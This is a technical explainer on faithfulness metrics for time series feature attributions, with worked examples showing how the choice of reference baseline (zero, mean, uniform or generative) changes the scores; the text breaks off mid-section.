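# Faithfulness metrics for feature attributions on time series and the choice of reference baseline

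## What is a faithful attribution, and why does testing one need a reference baseline?

A feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a machine-learning model's output. In a time series, a sequence of measurements over time, the parts are usually individual time steps. A recording from several sensors, or channels, has one score per time step for each channel. To test these scores with a faithfulness metric, researchers overwrite some of the time steps, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. The replacement values are the reference baseline. Common choices include an average, random noise and, for synthetic data, a fresh draw from the process that generated the series. The choice matters because the same attribution can score well with one baseline and badly with another.

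### An engine fault in 500 measurements

Time series classification means assigning a whole series to one of several classes. A typical example is FordA, a benchmark dataset from a 2008 competition at the IEEE World Congress on Computational Intelligence. Each series consists of 500 measurements of engine noise from a motor sensor, and the classifier must decide whether a particular fault is present. In *Timeseries classification from scratch*, a tutorial for the Keras software library, hfawaz (2020) reports that the dataset has 3,601 series for training and 1,320 for testing. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) trained two standard neural networks on FordA. ResNet classified 93.7% of the test series correctly, and InceptionTime classified 95.2% correctly.

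The FordA series come z-normalised. Z-normalisation subtracts from every value the mean of its series, $\mu$, and divides by the standard deviation, $\sigma$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every series then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The overall loudness of a recording disappears and only its shape remains.

An accuracy figure does not show which part of the engine noise led the network to its answer. An attribution for one FordA series is a list of 500 numbers, $r_1$ to $r_{500}$, which researchers usually draw as a heatmap along the curve. For example, a bright band over steps 180 to 220 would mean that this stretch contributed most to the output "fault".

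Different methods often produce different heatmaps for the same series. Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, drew five heatmaps for one FordA series and marked where they conflicted. Such conflicts can be large enough to matter for repairs. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LiteInception*, diagnosed faults in light aircraft from flight records of 2,048 time steps and averaged the attributions over 30 correctly classified flights per fault. For a cylinder compression fault, one method put the decisive segment in the first 9% of the flight and another put it between 30% and 90%. The flight data contain no label showing which method is right.

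### The attribution methods

Six methods recur in the literature on time series. Below, $f$ is the model's output for the class in question and $x_i$ is the value at step $i$.

- The gradient, or saliency, is the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$. It measures how quickly the output changes when the value at step $i$ moves a little.
- Gradient times input multiplies this slope by the value itself, which approximates the effect of setting the step to zero.
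- Integrated gradients begins at a chosen starting input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real series $x$ and accumulates the slopes on the way. The score of step $i$ is $(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$, and the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the series, each with a little random noise on top.
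- GradientSHAP averages the integrated-gradients calculation over many starting inputs, which it draws from the data.
- Feature occlusion overwrites one step or a short window with a fixed value and takes the resulting change in output as the score.

Feature occlusion needs only the model's outputs, while the rest need access to its gradients.

Two attributions can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated gradients from the starting input $(0, 0)$ gives each feature a score of ½. From $(1, 0)$ it gives scores of 0 and 1, since only the second feature changes along that path. Each result is correct for its starting input, so the scores are not defined until someone chooses one.

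### Faithful to the model

An attribution is faithful if its scores reflect what the model relies on, and plausible if it convinces a human. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), the standard source for this distinction, warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

Suppose the faulty engines in a training set were all recorded on the same test bench, which added a faint hum to the recordings. A network might learn to detect the hum instead of the fault. A heatmap that highlights the hum would then be faithful, even though an engineer would find it absurd. If the heatmap highlighted a knocking sound instead, it would look sensible but hide the network's reliance on the hum.

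The example also involves a further standard, agreement with the true signal in the data. Nobody knows exactly which steps carry that signal in real recordings, but in synthetic data the experimenter plants it and can record its location in a ground-truth mask. A localisation score measures how much the high attributions overlap with the mask. *XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023), a benchmark for explanations of time series classifiers, calls an attribution "reliable" if it matches the mask and "faithful" if it matches the model.

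In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found at most a weak average correlation between an attribution's overlap with the mask and the effect of overwriting its high-scoring steps. They used eight synthetic datasets, in which each series had 150 steps of random noise with one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a sine wave or a trend) at a random position. The average rank correlation between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and the class.

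The correlation may be weak partly because a network may need only the edges, where the level jumps, to detect a level shift. An attribution that highlights just those edges would then be faithful but miss most of the mask. Faults in the overwriting test could also weaken the correlation, and the experiment cannot separate these causes. A localisation score is therefore a doubtful substitute for a test of faithfulness, even on data where the experimenter planted the signal.

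Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general requirement of faithfulness, that an attribution accurately describe the model's behaviour, does not determine what the attribution claims. High scores on steps 180 to 220 could mean that the output depends on those steps, so removing them should lower it. They could also mean that those steps are sufficient, so keeping them and removing everything else should leave the output high. Shanklin and colleagues prove that metrics based on these two readings can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Testing either reading, however, requires removing time steps.

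### Why a test has to put something in

Removing a time step from a network's input is hard. A language model can take a sentence with a word deleted, but the FordA network in the Keras tutorial takes exactly 500 numbers. Some other networks would accept 499. Even then, cutting out step 200 puts steps 199 and 201 next to each other and moves every later value one step earlier, which is a further change to the recording. Leaving the value undefined doesn't work either, because in ordinary network arithmetic it makes every sum that contains it undefined, and therefore the output too.

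The same difficulty arises when sensors drop out while recording a time series. Wei and colleagues fill gaps in their flight records by linear interpolation before classifying them. *Time Series Classification through Diffeomorphic Time Warping (DiffTW)* (2026) tests a new classifier on a large public archive but leaves out datasets with missing values.

So a faithfulness metric overwrites. In the notation of Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a review of such metrics, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of features to keep and $x_0$ is the reference input. The altered input is

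$$x_{\mathcal{S}}^{(k)} = \begin{cases} x^{(k)} & \text{if } k \in \mathcal{S} \\ x_0^{(k)} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The second line of the formula causes a problem because overwriting a step both removes the old value and gives the model a new one. For example, setting one step to 0 in the middle of a stretch of engine noise that stays near 1.8 removes the information at that step, but also creates a sharp notch in the series. A network whose filters respond to sudden jumps may react to the notch. If its confidence in "fault" drops, we can't tell from the output alone whether the lost value or the notch caused the drop.

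The replacement values can reduce accuracy more than the loss of the original values does. Schlegel and colleagues replaced the time steps that an attribution method ranked highest, then did the same with an equal number of random steps, and averaged the normalised loss of accuracy over ten datasets. When the replacement was zero, a small convolutional network lost 0.25 for the steps picked by SHAP (a method based on Shapley values from game theory) and 0.17 for the random ones. With inversion, which replaces each value with the maximum minus that value, the losses were 0.46 and 0.45. Inversion turns a step near zero into a spike almost as high as the highest peak, and a few such spikes apparently reduced accuracy wherever they fell. Without the random comparison, the 0.46 would have looked like strong support for SHAP.

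Researchers call this the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the model's training data. Training does not constrain the network's output on such inputs, so the output may be arbitrary. For example, FordA is z-normalised, so every series has a standard deviation of 1. If a metric sets half of the steps to zero, and those steps accounted for half of the sum of squares, the altered series has a standard deviation of at most 0.71. Whatever its shape, it therefore differs from every series in the training data.

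Baer and colleagues suggest that a classifier may also learn to associate a particular replacement value, such as zero, with one of the classes. Replacing the important steps of a series from that class with zeros could then strengthen the prediction, even if the attribution had identified those steps correctly.

### Three meanings of "baseline"

The word "baseline" has three uses in this literature, and a single experiment can involve all of them, as in *NVExplain* (2026), which presents a method for explaining forecasts. Its faithfulness test replaces the highest-ranked past values with the mean of their channel over the dataset. That mean is a reference baseline, which is part of the metric. One of the tested methods, integrated gradients, needs a starting input $x'$, which many papers also call a baseline. This input is part of the attribution method and affects the attribution scores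 before testing begins. The other methods that *NVExplain* is compared against, including a random ranking, are baselines in the usual sense of methods to beat.

The first two are easy to confuse because they often take the same value. In *Engine Fault Detection*, a worked example on FordA, integrated gradients starts from a constant signal at the average of the series, and a metric could overwrite time steps with that same average. Integrated gradients would produce a different attribution from a different starting input, but the metric's reference baseline only affects how that attribution is tested. From here on, "baseline" alone means the value that the metric writes in.

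### Why zero is not empty

The practice of overwriting with zeros came to time series from image recognition, where researchers tested heatmaps by blanking out pixels. The network receives the same numbers from a black square as from a patch of night sky, even though a person may see the square as a hole in the picture.

In sensor data, a zero can carry information. Schlegel and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a zero in a time series could indicate an anomaly, which is what the classifier is meant to find in many applications. On a raw temperature channel, a sudden zero may mean a broken wire. In z-normalised engine noise, zero is the average level and the signal often passes through it, so a single zero will hardly stand out. Forty zeros in a row will, because the noise of a running engine does not stay constant for that many measurements.

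The meaning of zero thus depends on the scale of the data, which varies across benchmark datasets. The UCR archive, which contains FordA, originally supplied its series z-normalised, but its maintainers provide raw values for newer datasets where they can, according to *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018). Of the 85 datasets used in the DiffTW experiments, 70 came z-normalised and 9 still needed normalising. *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) adds that some datasets had been normalised incorrectly. Replacing a value with zero is the same as replacing it with the series mean on FordA, but the two can differ greatly on a raw dataset, so two papers that both report "zero replacement" may have run different tests.

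Höllig and colleagues extended the objection to averages, because the mean of a class may also be informative. For their synthetic series, they therefore took the replacement values from the process that generated the data.

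## How do the main metrics turn replacements into a score?

The main faithfulness metrics all measure how the model's output changes when an evaluator replaces the values at some time steps, but they score that change differently. Some compare the sizes of the attribution scores with the sizes of the drops in output, while others use only the order of the attribution scores.

### A series of four steps

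Take the series $x = (6, 1, 0, 1)$ and a linear model, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. With weights $w = (1, 7, 4, 1)$ the output is

$$f(x) = 1\cdot 6 + 7\cdot 1 + 4\cdot 0 + 1\cdot 1 = 14.$$

With a baseline of zero, overwriting step 1 lowers the output from 14 to 8, a drop of 6. Overwriting each step separately, always starting from the original series, gives drops of $(6, 7, 0, 1)$.

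The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so the plain gradient attribution is $(1, 7, 4, 1)$. Gradient times input is $(6, 7, 0, 1)$. The two differ at steps 1 and 3. Step 3 has a large weight, but its value is zero, so replacing it with zero does not change the output. Gradient times input equals the drops exactly, but only because the baseline is zero.

### Correlating scores with output drops

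Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features from an input, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class and correlated the drops with the features' relevance scores. Researchers usually call this the faithfulness estimate. For a series of $N$ steps with attribution scores $r_i$, where $x_{[i\to b]}$ is the series with step $i$ set to the baseline $b$, it is

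$$\operatorname*{corr}_{i=1,\dots,N}\big(r_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[i\to b]})\big).$$

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola needed no baseline for their own network, which computes a weighted sum of features, because they could set a feature's weight to zero. They warned that in an ordinary convolutional network, replacing pixels with black or average values only simulates removing them.

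In the example, gradient times input scores 1.00, while the plain gradient scores about 0.35. The plain gradient deviates from its mean of 3.25 by $(-2.25, 3.75, 0.75, -2.25)$, and the drops deviate from their mean of 3.5 by $(2.5, 3.5, -3.5, -2.5)$. The products of these deviations sum to 10.5, and dividing by $\sqrt{24.75 \times 37} \approx 30.3$ gives the correlation of about 0.35.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, extended the idea from single features to groups. Their faithfulness correlation overwrites a subset $S$ of fixed size and compares the drop with the sum of the scores in that subset:

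$$\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} r_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{[S\to b]})\Big).$$

The baseline affects the score only through the drop in the model's output. Bhatt and colleagues list several possible baselines, including the mean of the training data, an input for which the output is close to zero, and values from a generative model, but the definition works with any of them.

Subset size doesn't change the score in the example. Using all six pairs of steps again gives the plain gradient a score of 0.35, because the effects of steps in a linear model add up. In a neural network, steps interact, so scores for single steps and for groups of 50 can differ.

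The number of draws affects the score even for the linear model. A FordA series has 124,750 possible pairs of steps and about $10^{69}$ possible subsets of 50, so Bhatt and colleagues sample subsets at random and accept that the estimate may be inaccurate. If an evaluator draws only three of the six pairs in the four-step series, the plain gradient scores −0.63 with (1,2), (2,3) and (2,4), but 0.91 with (1,2), (2,4) and (3,4).

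Another choice is whether to measure the drop in the probability or in the logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for the logit, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured probabilities. If the 14 in the example is the logit of a two-class model, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-14})$, or 0.999999. Overwriting step 1 lowers it to 0.9997, and overwriting step 2 lowers it to 0.9991. The attributions' correlation with these drops is 0.89 for gradient times input and 0.72 for the plain gradient. The gap between the two correlations shrinks from 0.65 to 0.17, although the attributions and the replacement values are the same.

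The signs of the scores also affect the correlation. Subhash and colleagues note that some attribution methods give negative scores to steps that count against the predicted class, while others give only non-negative scores. If the last value of the series were −5 instead of 1, overwriting it with zero would raise the output by 5. The signed scores $(6, 7, 0, -5)$ would still correlate perfectly with the drops in output, but their absolute values would correlate at only 0.46.

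XTSC-Bench also uses faithfulness correlation, but the formula that Höllig and colleagues print differs from the original. If $r_i(z)$ is the score of step $i$ in an attribution of the series $z$, their formula amounts to

$$\operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} r_i\big(x_{[S\to b]}\big),\; f(x) - f(x_{[S\to b]})\Big).$$

Here the sum runs over attributions of the altered series, whereas Bhatt and colleagues use attributions of the original one. In the four-step example, gradient times input for an overwritten step would always be the weight times zero, so all the sums would be zero and the correlation would be undefined instead of 1.00. The difference is probably a misprint, since Höllig and colleagues present the formula as the existing metric and compute it with Quantus, a general software library for evaluating explanations. Anyone who reimplements the metric should follow the original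 definition.

### Infidelity

Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every attribution score leaves it unchanged. Infidelity is a squared error and does depend on scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top} r - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $I$ is the change that the evaluator subtracts from the series and $\mathbb{E}_I$ is the average over many such changes. Lower is better, and a perfect attribution scores 0. The baseline enters through $I$, which equals $x_i - b_i$ at each overwritten step and zero elsewhere.

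This formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so it suits scores that measure output per unit of input, such as the gradient. Overwriting step 1 of the example gives $I = (6, 0, 0, 0)$. The plain gradient correctly predicts a drop of $6 \times 1 = 6$, and its infidelity over the four single-step replacements is 0. Gradient times input predicts $6 \times 6 = 36$, and its infidelity is $(36 - 6)^2 / 4 = 225$. Faithfulness correlation ranks the two methods in the opposite order, with the same model, baseline and drops.

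Yeh and colleagues foresaw this problem and described a modified version of infidelity for attributions that already include multiplication by the input. In effect, it adds up the scores of the overwritten steps. Under this version, gradient times input has an infidelity of 0, and the plain gradient has an infidelity of $(25 + 16)/4 = 10.25$. They recommend comparing the two types of attribution separately. A results table that applies the same formula to both may mostly reflect their units.

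The choice of input changes can also determine which attribution scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that the best attribution approaches the gradient as single-feature changes shrink toward zero. If each change instead sets one feature to zero, multiplying the best attribution by the input gives feature occlusion with a zero baseline. They also allow noise around the baseline and random draws from several baselines.

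The number of draws also matters here. *Time to Focus* (Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) compared twelve attribution methods on six time series datasets, using 100 altered samples per method. The worst method's infidelity was on average only 7.2% above the best's, so sampling error could plausibly change the methods' ranking.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve accumulates replacements, whereas the metrics so far start from the original series each time. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, ranked the pixels of an image by attribution, overwrote them progressively from the highest-ranked down, and plotted the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels overwritten. The deletion score is the area under this curve. A low area is good because it means the probability fell early.

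The insertion curve starts from an image without its details and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good. If $T_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring steps and $T_k^c$ contains all the others, the curves for a time series are

$$\text{Del}(k) = f(x_{[T_k\to b]}), \qquad \text{Ins}(k) = f(x_{[T_k^c\to b]}), \qquad k = 0, \dots, N.$$

For the four-step series, gradient times input ranks the steps in the order 2, 1, 4, 3. The plain gradient ranks step 2 first and step 3 second, with steps 1 and 4 tied for third. The table shows the output as replacements accumulate and the area under each curve, with the horizontal axis running from 0 to 1.

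| Attribution (order of replacement) | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (2, 1, 4, 3) | 14 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Plain gradient (2, 3, 1, 4) | 14 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Plain gradient (2, 3, 4, 1) | 14 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6.75 |

Gradient times input wins either way, but the tie-breaking rule alone moves the plain gradient's area from 5.50 to 6.75.

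Petsiuk and colleagues used a different baseline for each curve. For deletion, they set pixels to a constant, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. For insertion, they started from a blurred image, because restoring pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp outlines, and the classifier might label an oval patch as a balloon. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a related metric, averages the drops along the deletion curve. According to Shanklin and colleagues, its original version filled image regions with uniform random values.

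Researchers have applied both curves to time series with simpler baselines. *TimeREISE* (2022) starts insertion from a series of mean values. Mercier and colleagues standardised their data, so the mean was zero, and used zero as the baseline for both deletion and insertion. Both papers track classification performance over many series instead of the probability for each one. This measure is coarser because if the probability of the correct class in a two-class problem falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the classification is still correct and the curve does not change.

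A flat baseline can also make insertion too easy. Mercier and colleagues measured the share of time steps they had to restore before the model's predictions matched the original ones for 90% of the series. On a dataset of point anomalies, all twelve methods needed 1% of the steps. The model may have classified a flat series as normal, in which case most predictions matched before any step was restored. On FordA, the methods needed between 33% and 90%.

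*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion begins near the real input, while insertion begins at an arbitrary baseline far from it. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) agrees and adds that the first few steps largely determine both scores. The argument is sound for those first steps, but a deletion curve that covers the whole series ends at the same baseline. Preferring deletion also favors the attribution method proposed in *Making Sense of Dependence*, which does best on deletion, while the method from *RISE* does best on insertion.

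Stopping deletion early keeps the inputs closer to the real data, but there is no standard stopping point. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that most studies overwrite the whole image, while others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. Areas under curves that stop at different points are not comparable.

Evaluators must also choose whether to replace single time steps or contiguous blocks. Yeh and colleagues removed square patches from images instead of scattered pixels, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when the surrounding pixels remain. The same reasoning applies to a smooth time series, where steps 199 and 201 nearly determine step 200.

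Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, used both versions. One overwrites the highest-scoring steps individually and averages the model's confidence along the curve. The other overwrites a single block around the highest-scoring step and records the drop in confidence. Both use the dataset mean at each time step as the baseline. They warn that the block version favours attributions whose high scores lie close together, and that it can misjudge a series with several decisive stretches.

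### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Evaluators can also read off a single point from each curve. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which come from research on text classification, use a fixed set $R$ of important features, usually the $k$ highest-scoring ones:

$$\text{Comp} = f(x) - f(x_{[R\to b]}), \qquad \text{Suff} = f(x) - f(x_{[R^c\to b]}).$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after overwriting the important features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after overwriting everything else, so lower is better. With $k = 2$ in the four-step example, gradient times input selects steps 1 and 2, which gives a comprehensiveness of 13 and a sufficiency of 1. The plain gradient selects steps 2 and 3 and scores 7 on both.

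In the original versions of both metrics, the evaluator deletes words and needs no baseline, but with a series of fixed length the evaluator needs one. When $R$ is small, sufficiency depends on the baseline more than comprehensiveness does. If $R$ is the top 10% of a FordA series, comprehensiveness overwrites 50 steps and sufficiency overwrites 450. The evaluator is again free to choose the size of $R$. According to Shanklin and colleagues, one variant averages the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

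An example by Shanklin and colleagues shows how far these metrics can disagree when features interact. Their model has four features, all equal to 1, an output of 20 and a baseline of zero. Overwriting the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the attribution $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ has an infidelity of 0. Overwriting its top two features lowers the output by only 14, whereas overwriting features 3 and 4 together lowers it by 19, because either one can largely make up for the loss of the other. An attribution that ranks features 3 and 4 highest therefore scores best on comprehensiveness, while a third attribution, whose top two are features 2 and 3, scores best on sufficiency.

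An evaluator who overwrites one feature at a time cannot detect this kind of redundancy. It is probably common in time series, where neighbouring steps often carry nearly the same information.

### The degradation score

A deletion curve can fall steeply because the attribution is good or because the replacement values disrupt the model wherever they go. The degradation score corrects for this by overwriting the series twice, once in most-relevant-first order and once in least-relevant-first order. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, introduced it for images by turning an existing deletion test into a single number. Baer and colleagues define it for a time series as

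$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(\text{PC}_{\text{LeRF},i} - \text{PC}_{\text{MoRF},i}\big),$$

where $\text{PC}_{\text{LeRF},i}$ and $\text{PC}_{\text{MoRF},i}$ are the model's confidence in the class after $i$ replacements in least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first order. The baseline enters both curves. If the replacements do the same damage in either order, the two curves coincide and the score is 0. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means that overwriting the supposedly irrelevant steps did more damage.

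For gradient times input in the four-step example, the outputs after one to four replacements are $(7, 1, 0, 0)$ in most-relevant-first order and $(14, 13, 7, 0)$ in least-relevant-first order. The average difference between the two orders is $26/4 = 6.5$. Dividing this by the original output of 14 puts it on the same scale as a probability and gives a degradation score of 0.46. The plain gradient scores 0.21 or 0.04, depending on how the evaluator breaks the tie between steps 1 and 4.

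When the baseline is fixed and $m = N$, the degradation score is the average height of the insertion curve minus that of the deletion curve, apart from a small factor for the number of points. This is because overwriting the least relevant steps leaves the most relevant ones in place, so the least-relevant-first curve is the insertion curve in reverse. With a random baseline, the relationship holds only on average over the draws.

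The score depends on how much of the series the evaluator overwrites. If the evaluator stops after two replacements in the example, gradient times input scores 0.68 instead of 0.46. Baer and colleagues weight all replacements equally, but note that an earlier version for time series used cubic weights to emphasise the early gap between the curves.

The score of 0.46 is also the highest any attribution can reach on this series with a zero baseline and all four steps overwritten, because gradient times input already ranks the steps by their true drops. A score well below 1 therefore doesn't necessarily mean the attribution is poor. Degradation scores are useful for comparing attributions of the same model on the same series with the same baseline, but not for judging an attribution in isolation.

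A high score is evidence only about the order of the steps. The attribution $(3, 4, 1, 2)$ would also score 0.46, although its values are far from the drops in confidence. A high score shows that overwriting the high-ranked steps with this baseline lowers the model's confidence more than overwriting the low-ranked ones. It doesn't show that the model found the true signal in the data, which localisation scores are meant to test. It also doesn't show that confidence fell because the original values were removed rather than because the baseline values were added.

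Comparing the two orders also does not remove every effect of the replacement values. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that blanking out irrelevant parts of brain scans pushed a classifier towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. If a time series classifier has a similar bias towards "no fault", overwriting a fault-free series in either order will hardly lower the classifier's confidence. The degradation score will then be close to 0 even for a perfect attribution.

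## What do the mean, uniform and generative baselines put in place of a removed value?

The formulas for these metrics all contain a replacement value $b$, which the evaluator chooses. *Helper Functions*, a catalogue by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) of ways to alter inputs, warns that this choice can significantly affect a metric's results and their interpretation. Some baselines fill the removed steps with a constant or an average, while others use random draws.

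### Definitions

Let $x$ be a series of $N$ steps with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $x_i^{(j)}$ be the value at step $i$ of the $j$-th of $M$ training series. The right-hand column applies each definition to step 3 of the four-step series $(6, 1, 0, 1)$.

| Baseline | Value written at removed step $i$ | At step 3 of $(6, 1, 0, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | 0 |
| Series mean | $\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k x_k$ | 2 |
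| Dataset mean at a time step | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_j x_i^{(j)}$ | depends on the training set |
| Local-window mean | average of the values within $w$ steps of $i$, here without $x_i$ itself | 1, for $w = 1$ |
| Minimum ("black") or maximum ("white") | $\min_k x_k$ or $\max_k x_k$ | 0 or 6 |
| Uniform | a draw, equally likely anywhere from $\min_k x_k$ to $\max_k x_k$ | anything from 0 to 6 |
| Matched Gaussian | a draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ | centred on 2, standard deviation 2.3 |
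| Known generative | $\tilde{x}_i$, where $\tilde{x}$ is a fresh series from the process that made the background | depends on the process |

The names "black" and "white" come from image recognition. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) defines the black and white baselines as the minimum and maximum of the current input. For series with several channels, evaluators usually compute averages and ranges separately for each channel. Forecasting papers also use each channel's mean over all series and time steps in the dataset.

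### How a constant or an average can carry information

Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained a forecaster on 174,685 series of grocery sales. Missing days count as zero sales in this dataset, and a second channel is 1 on days with a promotion and 0 on all others. Setting both channels to zero is therefore not neutral, because it represents a day with no sales and no promotion. A mean would not be neutral in the promotion channel either, because a value such as 0.3 never occurs there.

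The series mean has a different weakness, because the removed steps contribute to it. Suppose a series of 100 steps is flat at 0 except for 20 steps at height 5, and this raised stretch identifies the class. The series mean is 1, so replacing all 20 steps with it leaves a raised stretch of height 1. Z-normalisation does not help, because it moves the flat part to −0.5 and the raised part to 2, and the new mean of 0 is still above the flat part by a fifth of the original height. A model that responds to any raised stretch may therefore still recognise the class after all 20 steps have been replaced.

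The dataset mean at a time step depends much less on the series under test, but it is meaningful only if step $i$ plays the same role in every series. If all the series are heartbeats aligned at their peaks, the dataset mean is an average heartbeat. Replacing a patient's peak with this mean inserts a typical peak, so it removes only the patient's difference from the average. In FordA, the recordings probably start at unrelated points in the engine's cycle. If so, the peaks and troughs of the 3,601 training series nearly cancel, and the mean at any step will typically lie within about 0.02 of zero, which makes it almost the same as the zero baseline.

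Unequal class sizes also pull the dataset mean towards the larger class. Suppose 90% of the training series are normal and have the value 0 at some step, while the other 10% are faulty and have the value 2. The dataset mean at that step is 0.2. Replacing the value in a faulty series with this mean makes the step look almost normal, so confidence in "fault" should fall. In a normal series, the same replacement changes the value by only 0.2, so confidence in "normal" will hardly change even if the attribution is perfect.

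A local-window mean fits its surroundings best but may remove very little. In the series with the raised stretch of 20 steps, a window of two steps on each side lies entirely inside the stretch for 16 of those steps. Overwriting any of these 16 steps replaces a 5 with a 5. Local averages therefore suit short spikes better than long shifts in level. If the evaluator overwrites a whole block, the window must also exclude every removed step, since the removed values would otherwise affect the average.

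### How random draws can carry information

The case for random replacement is that a model cannot associate a particular value with a class if the value keeps changing. But random replacement makes the metric random, so the evaluator has to average over several draws.

Uniform sampling makes every value in the range equally likely, but in most series extreme values are rare. A third of uniform draws on $[-3, 3]$ lie further than 2 from zero, compared with about 5% of the values in a normally distributed series with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the classifier detects faults from spikes, the replacement may itself look like a fault. The range also depends only on the minimum and maximum of the series. A single faulty reading of 12 in a series that otherwise stays between −3 and 3 would place 60% of the replacement values above 3.

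Matched Gaussian draws avoid this excess of extreme values because they have the right mean and spread, but some can still be impossible. For the series $(6, 1, 0, 1)$, about a fifth would be negative, which would make no sense if the numbers were sales. Drawing from values that occur in the dataset prevents this, but such draws, like Gaussian ones, ignore the order of the series. If the background is independent noise, where neighbouring steps are unrelated, the order doesn't matter and Gaussian draws with the right mean and variance are ideal.

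A fresh background drawn from a known generator has typical values and the right texture, and lacks only the class signal that the experimenter planted. This works only if the background is the same for every class, and rescaling can break that condition. In the example with the raised stretch, z-normalisation after planting moved the background from 0 to −0.5. A fresh background at 0 would then be half a standard deviation too high, which could reveal the class. The evaluator therefore has to shift and scale the fresh series exactly as the original was.

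### The rule in XTSC-Bench and the range of "uniform"

Höllig and colleagues applied these considerations in XTSC-Bench, which draws replacement values from the generator only for its own synthetic series. For other data, it uses a baseline supplied by the user or, if there is none, uniform replacement. Höllig's doctoral thesis, *Methods for Enhancing Industrial Applications with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the same rule.

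For real data, the advice to replace removed values with uniform draws comes from experiments on synthetic data. In those experiments, uniform draws gave faithfulness scores similar on average to those from the known generator. This supports the advice only indirectly, because the comparison included no real series.

Following the advice also requires knowing the range from which values are drawn, which Höllig and colleagues do not state. The documentation of Quantus, the library behind XTSC-Bench, gives no range for its "uniform" option either. It describes the mean, black and white options as based on the input, but not the uniform option. Read literally, the documentation suggests a fixed range, perhaps 0 to 1, rather than the range of the series.

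The two readings would lead to nearly the same draws on the synthetic data in XTSC-Bench, because Höllig and colleagues normalise those series "to zero and one", which presumably means a range from 0 to 1. They lead to different draws on a z-normalised series such as those in FordA. If its values follow a normal distribution, only about a third of them lie between 0 and 1, and uniform draws from that interval would raise the removed stretch by half a standard deviation on average. Quantus also accepts an array of replacement values, so users can avoid the ambiguity by drawing the values themselves.

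Faithfulness correlation in Quantus uses a "black" baseline by default, not a uniform or mean one, although the library's description of the metric mentions a "zero baseline or average of set". Black and zero are the same for an image whose darkest pixel is 0, but not for a z-normalised series. If "black" is the minimum of the input, as in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, the default replaces every removed step with the lowest value in the series. The metric also replaces 224 features at a time by default, which is 45% of a FordA series. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* uses the same two settings for photographs, which they probably suit better than sensor data.

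Uniform replacement is also easy to confuse with uniform noise. The noise function in Quantus keeps the original value and adds a random number to it, by default between −0.02 and 0.02. A step at 1.8 in a z-normalised series would become a value between 1.78 and 1.82, so the model would still receive almost all the information at that step. Such a test measures sensitivity to tiny changes. A paper that reports "uniform perturbation" therefore needs to specify whether random numbers replaced the original values or were added to them.

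### How large a jump each baseline creates

A simple smooth series shows how far each baseline departs from the original signal. In a first-order autoregression, each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

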